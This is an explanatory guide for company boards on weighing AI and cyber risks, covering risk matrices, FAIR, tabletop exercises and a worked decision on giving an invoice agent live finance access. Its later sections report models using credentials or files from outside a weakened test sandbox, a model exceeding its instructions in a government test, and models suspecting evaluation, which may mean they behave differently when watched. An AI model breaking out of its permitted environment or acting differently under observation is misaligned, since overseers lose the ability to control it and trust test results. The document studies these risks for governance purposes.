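The second warning left out most of what the panel had supplied. It was unclear at first whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's papers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's agency, called the discovery new, valid and separate from the papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness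 and said that the public generally "should not worry about their bank account security". On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the missing details caused a panic. He writes that people pieced together hints from executives and experts who might or might not have had inside knowledge. One source told the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that a widely used method was "broken", a word cryptographers use differently from most people.

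This comparison is a weak test of whether openness prevents alarm, because the undisclosed discoveries are also more serious and nobody measured the panic. The open approach had problems too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) mentions days of speculation about a "bombshell" before Anthropic published. The agencies also had a good reason for secrecy, because details could help an attacker.

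Secrecy can also cause false reassurance. A director who read that NIST "remains confident" might have thought the matter was settled, but NIST meant its new standards, and many companies still use the old ones. Whitehouse showed that an official can keep the algorithms secret and still say who is in danger, who isn't, and whether two pieces of news are connected.

To a director, "no immediate threat" and "accelerate immediately" may sound contradictory. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how both can be true. A company should already have started switching if:

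years the data must stay secret + years the switch will take > years until someone can break the encryption

Suppose a company's records must stay secret for ten years, switching to new encryption takes three, and an attack on the current encryption is eight years away. Ten plus three is more than eight, so the company is already late, because a spy can copy the encrypted records today and read them later. A company whose data needs protecting for only a month doesn't need to hurry. The agencies' warning applied to both companies, but a board could use this rule to tell which kind it oversees.

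### Rehearsing a disaster

In a tabletop exercise, leaders act out a crisis, such as an AI agent paying false invoices. The crisis is a premise of the exercise, so the exercise gives no evidence about how likely such a crisis is. But the participants spend hours imagining it, and that alone may change their estimates. In experiments John Carroll published in 1978, people who imagined one candidate winning the US presidential election then thought that candidate more likely to win.

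The best-documented AI exercise is *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that the games highlighted how AI races destabilise the world and how much depends on international cooperation. These observations come from people who ran the games, and they don't show how far players' estimates moved or whether the new estimates were more accurate. The game's designers had also built their own assumptions about AI into its rules.

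In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) described six conflicts to participants and asked them to predict what the parties would decide. People using their own judgment were right 28% of the time, while groups who acted out the roles were right 64% of the time. Role-play may therefore help a board predict how a regulator or an extortionist would behave once a crisis begins, but the study did not test whether it helps people estimate how likely the crisis is.

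An exercise can still give a board a sound reason to worry more. Suppose directors learn that nobody on weekend duty is authorized to switch off the payments agent, so an error that costs $100,000 an hour would run for 48 hours instead of four. The loss would rise from $400,000 to $4.8 million, and the expected loss would rise twelvefold even though an error is no more likely. If directors wrote down their estimates of the probability and cost before and after the exercise, the chair could see which had changed. What they learned would justify a higher cost estimate, but they would need another reason to raise the probability.

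### The case for a vivid warning

Leaders often worry too little at first, so a frightening briefing may make their judgment more accurate. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 90% chance of not happening during a director's ten years on a board. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who learned about gambles by trying them gave rare outcomes too little weight, while people who read the odds tended to give them too much. A director with years of uneventful experience resembles the first group, and a description of the danger may be the only thing that corrects their underestimate.

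The banks' response to Mythos supports the argument. The security measures in the lawyers' memo were old advice, yet some large banks had been taking weeks to make repairs that they later completed in days.

Whether an exaggerated warning does harm depends on the cost of the response. Suppose the evidence supports a 3% chance of a $200 million loss (an expected loss of $6 million). The directors had assumed a 0.2% chance ($400,000), and a dramatic briefing raises their estimate to 15% ($30 million).

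| Cost of removing the risk | Decision at 0.2% | Decision at 3% (the evidence) | Decision at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Refuse | Buy | Buy |
| $20 million | Refuse | Refuse | Buy |

The alarmed board correctly buys the cheap safeguard that the complacent one would have skipped, but it also wastes money on the expensive one. Faster repairs are closer to the cheap safeguard. A hurried replacement of a company's encryption could be closer to the expensive one, since Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

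A gifted speaker can also make a trivial risk as frightening as a grave one, so vivid warnings may make a board take rare dangers more seriously without helping it tell which are grave. To learn whose warnings to heed, a board needs warnings that it can check later. PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic's Mythos Exposes Security Gaps* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 5 May that companies had six to 12 months to repair their software. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Both warnings have deadlines, whereas none has been reported from the Treasury meeting. Neither warning includes a probability, and to score the NCSC warning, a board would first have to ask how much of an attack AI must carry out for it to count as "AI-powered".

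## Layouts for a board paper on AI risk, with a worked example

A vivid account can make a small AI risk look as serious as a large one, so boards need a way to compare risks. A popular method is the risk matrix, or heat map, a grid with likelihood on one axis and size of loss on the other. Managers place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows how much weight directors should give that risk.

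### Where risk matrices go wrong

In the simplest version, each side of the grid has two bands. Suppose a company splits them at a 10% chance and a $10 million loss. It colours a risk red if both figures are in the upper band, amber if only one is, and green if neither is. These are four illustrative risks for the coming year:

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
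| Chatbot gives unlawful advice | 11% | $11 million | Red | $1.21 million |
| Customer data leaks | 9% | $95 million | Amber | $8.55 million |
| AI service goes down | 14% | $1 million | Amber | $0.14 million |
| Agent pays forged invoices | 9% | $9 million | Green | $0.81 million |

The matrix ranks the chatbot above the data leak, although the leak's expected loss is seven times as large. Moving the dividing lines would only create the same problem for other risks. Good reasons for not ranking by expected loss alone usually make this error worse. For example, if losing $95 million would bankrupt the company, directors should give the leak even more weight than its expected loss suggests.

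In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. The small grid above shows why. Every red risk has an expected loss above $1 million and every green one is below that, so the colours always rank a red risk and a green risk correctly. Any other pair could be ranked wrongly or get the same colour. If risks are spread evenly over the four cells, only one pair in eight consists of a red and a green.

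A matrix can also rank risks worse than chance when rarer failures cause larger losses. The forged invoices are rated green, but their expected loss is almost six times that of the amber service failure. A board that followed the colours would deal with the wrong one first, whereas a coin toss would give the right order half the time. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

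Cox also proved that a matrix's colours can agree even roughly with expected losses only if the matrix follows certain rules, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. These rules make every cell in the lowest-likelihood row green. That row runs down to a probability of zero, so it includes risks with almost no expected loss, but it also includes the rare disasters that people fear most from AI. If a company colours the worst of those cells red to keep directors looking at it, a one-in-a-billion disaster will be red too.

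Two managers can also rate the same risk differently. If a leak could cost from $1 million to $95 million, one may rate the typical loss and the other the worst case, and the colour won't show which one each chose.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of the matrix reply that the discussion matters more than the colour. To place a risk on the grid, managers from different departments have to argue about how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The grid also keeps a workshop focused and fits the result on one page. Defenders also object that critics study the grid in isolation, when the result depends on how well the company has defined its bands and who supplies the ratings.

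The evidence for this defence is mostly practitioners' experience. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. The argument is also stronger for the managers who fill in the grid than for directors, who see only the finished page. Directors may discuss a risk marked red but usually won't discuss one marked green, so a risk with the wrong colour gets the wrong amount of attention. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, argues that people who debate whether a probability rates a 3 or a 4 would do better to map possible accidents and check the controls that should prevent them.

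A company that likes the one-page view of a risk matrix can replace the cells with a chart that plots each risk as a dot. The probability and loss scales rise tenfold at each step, and diagonal lines connect points with the same expected loss. For example, a 10% chance of losing $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million lie on the same line. The chart still requires numerical estimates, though, and many companies use a matrix because they don't have any.

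### FAIR and the loss-exceedance curve

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for producing those numbers for cyber risk. Jackson and colleagues call it the most mature attempt to measure cyber risk as insurers do. Its three main inputs are how often attackers try, how often they succeed, and how much each success costs. The analyst gives a range for each, and a computer simulates thousands of possible years, as in the attack models for AI risk.

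The results are easiest to read as a loss-exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. As an illustration, suppose thieves try to trick a payments agent four times a year and succeed 5% of the time. The chance of a theft in any one year is then roughly 20%.

| Loss greater than | Chance if a theft happens | Rough chance this year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 95% | 19% |
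| $1 million | 50% | 10% |
| $5 million | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| $10 million | 5% | 1% |

A board can set its limits on the same scale. If it will accept at most a 0.5% chance of losing more than $10 million in a year, this agent's risk is twice the limit. A better filter that halved the thieves' success rate would bring the risk within the limit. A coloured square or a single expected loss would not have shown this.

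According to Jackson and colleagues, methods like FAIR were designed for human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, and they can't represent AI systems that attack on their own or abilities that improve quickly. Suppose a new model comes out in July and raises the thieves' success rate from 5% to 20%. The expected number of thefts that year rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but an analyst who relied on last year's records would still report 0.2.

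The method is also harder to apply when the company's own agent causes the trouble. An analyst can count attempted break-ins from outside, but not how often an agent will come across a password it shouldn't use. Traditional risk models also depend on people being able to list the possible failures in advance, but language models can fail in ways that hide the error.

Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks as one improvement. These diagrams show which events depend on which, with a probability for each link. An analyst who raises the estimate of an attacker's AI skill can see the effect on every later step of the attack. But a large network needs many probabilities that only experts can supply, and experts find it hard to calibrate them well.

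### Helping officials respond to numbers

Leaders may respond too little to differences between numbers, even when the numbers are good. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies. Most were senior, and all had jobs involving evidence about government programmes. Each participant read descriptions of six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, from a list that ran up to $1 billion. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, what kind of result it had and how long the effects lasted. The strongest version of a programme had 1,000 times the impact of the weakest.

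They measured responsiveness as an elasticity, which is the percentage rise in valuation for each 1% rise in impact. An elasticity of 1 means that a programme with twice the impact gets twice the valuation. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, which Toma and Bell describe as a 33% rise in valuation when impact rises by 100%. (On the logarithmic scale they used, an exact doubling works out closer to 26%.)

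Two aids helped. One showed a strong and a weaker version of the same programme side by side. The other was a calculator that combined the facts into a single figure, the yearly cost per person helped.

| What officials saw | Elasticity | Implied rise in valuation for 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | About 10 times |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | About 60 times |
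| One programme with the calculator | 0.53 | About 40 times |
| Full response to impact | 1 | 1,000 times |

The calculator gave officials no new facts, so they must have found the existing ones hard to combine. Both aids worked mainly by lowering officials' valuations of weak programmes. The side-by-side layout made it clear which of two programmes was stronger, but did less to help them tell the weaker versions apart. Officials who had already used one of the aids did no better on later programmes without it, so a board paper would need to include the comparison every time.

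Two findings count against the explanation that the officials didn't care much about impact, which would mean their low response was not a mistake. The first is that the aids worked. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* also describes a companion experiment in which members of the public were asked how much people's valuations change if a programme's impact rises tenfold, and the typical answer was tenfold.

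The experiment measured how officials value programmes, not how they judge risks. It also recorded first impressions of invented cases, and only 13% of the people invited took part. Directors may respond differently to a frightening risk, since dread makes people less sensitive to probability. But a director reading about an AI risk has the similar task of combining a rate, a number of uses and the size of a loss into one judgment.

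The aids may hurt calibration. With the calculator, 46% of the officials felt more certain and 13% felt less certain. A board might accept a wrong figure with the same added confidence.

### One finding in three common layouts

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

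Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested whether the model would stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

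UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the British government's own tests. In one test, a pre-release version of a model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

Suppose a company has an invoice agent that works on a copy of its financial data. The board must decide whether to move the agent to Fable 5.2 and give it access to the live finance system in January, or keep it on the copy until July. The company and its figures are illustrative.

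The heat map has one line on the subject:

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Trend | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent exceeds its permissions | Low | Under $10 million | Improving | Green |

A director would probably conclude that there was nothing to discuss. The "low" comes from Anthropic's overall rating, which concerns catastrophic harm, not this company's invoices. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still "low", but wrote that such assessments "ultimately" depend on "vibes", even if they mostly lead to good decisions. "Improving" depends on choosing Mythos 5 as the comparison, since the model is about the same as Opus 5.5. The UK result is missing.

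The technical summary is more complete:

> In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. It said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. In separate UK tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

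All of this is accurate, but a director can't tell from it whether 3.1% is a lot or what it means for invoices. The fall from 39% might reassure one director, and the 96% might worry another. The officials in Toma and Bell's study also had every fact they needed on the page but struggled to combine them. The board would probably ask the presenter whether the agent is safe and accept the answer.

The third version is a story:

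> In August, a British government institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a test and affected real people and organisations. Its successor behaves better in tests, but almost always considers whether it is being tested. In January, we plan to give this successor access to our finance system.

A director might well picture a model waiting for its chance, and vote no. Every sentence in the story is true, but it leaves out the 3.1% and the details of the test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the incident involved nine of 43 test runs, and that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models. The story does make directors notice that good behaviour in a test may not continue outside one, which the heat map omits.

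A writer could as easily tell a reassuring story about engineers who cut a dangerous behaviour by more than 90%. Two trade-press headlines came close to doing this. Pogorelec's refers to "less sandbox-breaking behavior", and Kovacs's (2026) is *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Nobody has tested these layouts on directors, so the reactions described here are predictions.

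### A structured estimate, line by line

The fourth layout starts from the decision the board has to make:

| Line | What the board paper says (company figures are illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Question and deadline | Will the agent use a login or file it has no permission to use in the live finance system between 5 January and 30 June 2027, without our controls stopping it? Internal audit will answer from the access logs by 15 July. |
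| Comparison | In Anthropic's tests, the model crossed a similar line in 3.1% of scenarios. Opus 5.5, which our agent uses now, did so in 3.3%, and Mythos 5 in 39%. |
| Probability and range | 11%. The figure is 6% if Anthropic's tests are a fair guide, and 27% if the model is five times as likely to cross the line in real work. |
| Confidence | Low. We have no record of this agent in live use, and several inputs are our own guesses. |
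| Strongest rival reading | The model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. In a UK test, a pre-release version considered this in 96% of cases. |
| What would change the estimate | 100 trial tasks that the model can't distinguish from real work. About 3 violations would point to 6%, and about 15 would point to 27%. |
| Decision | Live access would save $300,000 by June. An incident would cost about $4 million, so an 11% chance means an expected loss of about $450,000. Keep the agent on the copy unless new evidence brings the estimate below 7.5%. |

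Internal audit can settle this question, unlike "Is the model safe?" If the wording left out "without our controls stopping it", the board might count a blocked attempt as a failure.

The most useful comparison is with the model the company uses now. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is small enough that the board should treat the two as equal. The board should also ask for the result for Mythos 5.1, the version between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. It should ask how many scenarios the test included as well, because 31 violations in 1,000 scenarios are much stronger evidence than one in 32.

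The probability takes the most work. Anthropic's scenarios took place in a weakened sandbox, so 3.1% is not the rate for everyday tasks. The company's risk officer therefore estimates that the agent will face ten comparable situations by June, and that the company's controls will stop 80% of violations. If Anthropic's tests are a fair guide, the chance of at least one violation getting through is:

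1 − (1 − 0.031 × 0.2)¹⁰ = 6%

If the model is five times as likely to cross the line in real work, 0.031 becomes 0.155 and the answer is 27%. The officer thinks there is a one-in-four chance of this, so the combined estimate is 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 27%, or about 11%. A manager might call both 6% and 11% "unlikely", but the company's heat map would show 6% as green and 11% as amber.

The five-times assumption is a guess, and the published results don't rule out a much higher rate. Suppose the 96% applied to Anthropic's tests too, and the model never crossed the line when it considered that it might be in a test. All the violations would then come from the other 4% of scenarios, and the model would have crossed the line in 3.1/4, or about 78%, of those. This extreme is unlikely because the two results come from different tests, and a careful model might routinely mention that it could be in a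 test without believing it or behaving differently. The company's normal security should also be stronger than a weakened sandbox, which would make the true rate lower.

To check the rival reading, directors could ask the vendor whether the model crossed the line more often in the scenarios where it did not mention a test. If the rates were similar, the officer could give the rival reading less weight but not rule it out, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

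The estimate also depends on how well the company's monitoring works. If its controls stopped only 60% of violations, the 6% would become 12%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the report behind the UK institute's post, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The officer should therefore recalculate whenever the vendor replaces the model.

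Without the confidence line, directors might treat 11% like a figure based on hundreds of similar companies.

The line on what would change the estimate is useful here because the two readings predict very different results. The hard part is building tasks that a model this good at spotting tests won't recognise. The company could use old invoices and real procedures on its copy of the data, and leave fake logins where the agent might find them. A clean result still wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might have recognised the test.

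The officer can also calculate what such a trial is worth. If it showed for certain that the 6% was right, the board would approve live access and gain about $60,000 ($300,000 minus an expected loss of about $240,000). The officer thinks there is a 75% chance of that result, so even a perfect trial is worth only about $45,000. If a consultant quoted $200,000 for the trial, the board should refuse and keep the agent on the copy.

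The decision line shows how much depends on the rival reading. At 6%, the board should approve live access, but a weight of more than about 7% on the rival reading changes the answer. A manager who wants approval could therefore write 5% instead of 25%. The structured layout doesn't prevent this, but unlike a green square, it shows directors the number, so they can ask for the reason behind it.

A board with thirty risks can't read thirty of these pages, and each takes time to prepare. They are most worthwhile when a decision is due and a different estimate could change it. The layout works less well for the gravest AI risks. A company that only uses AI has no decision that depends much on whether people will lose control of AI by 2040, and no trial it could run this winter would change the estimate much. An AI developer's board faces such decisions whenever it considers a release. Its paper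 could use the same lines, but the answer to the main question might come too late to help, so the board would have to rely more on the rival reading and on questions it can check sooner.
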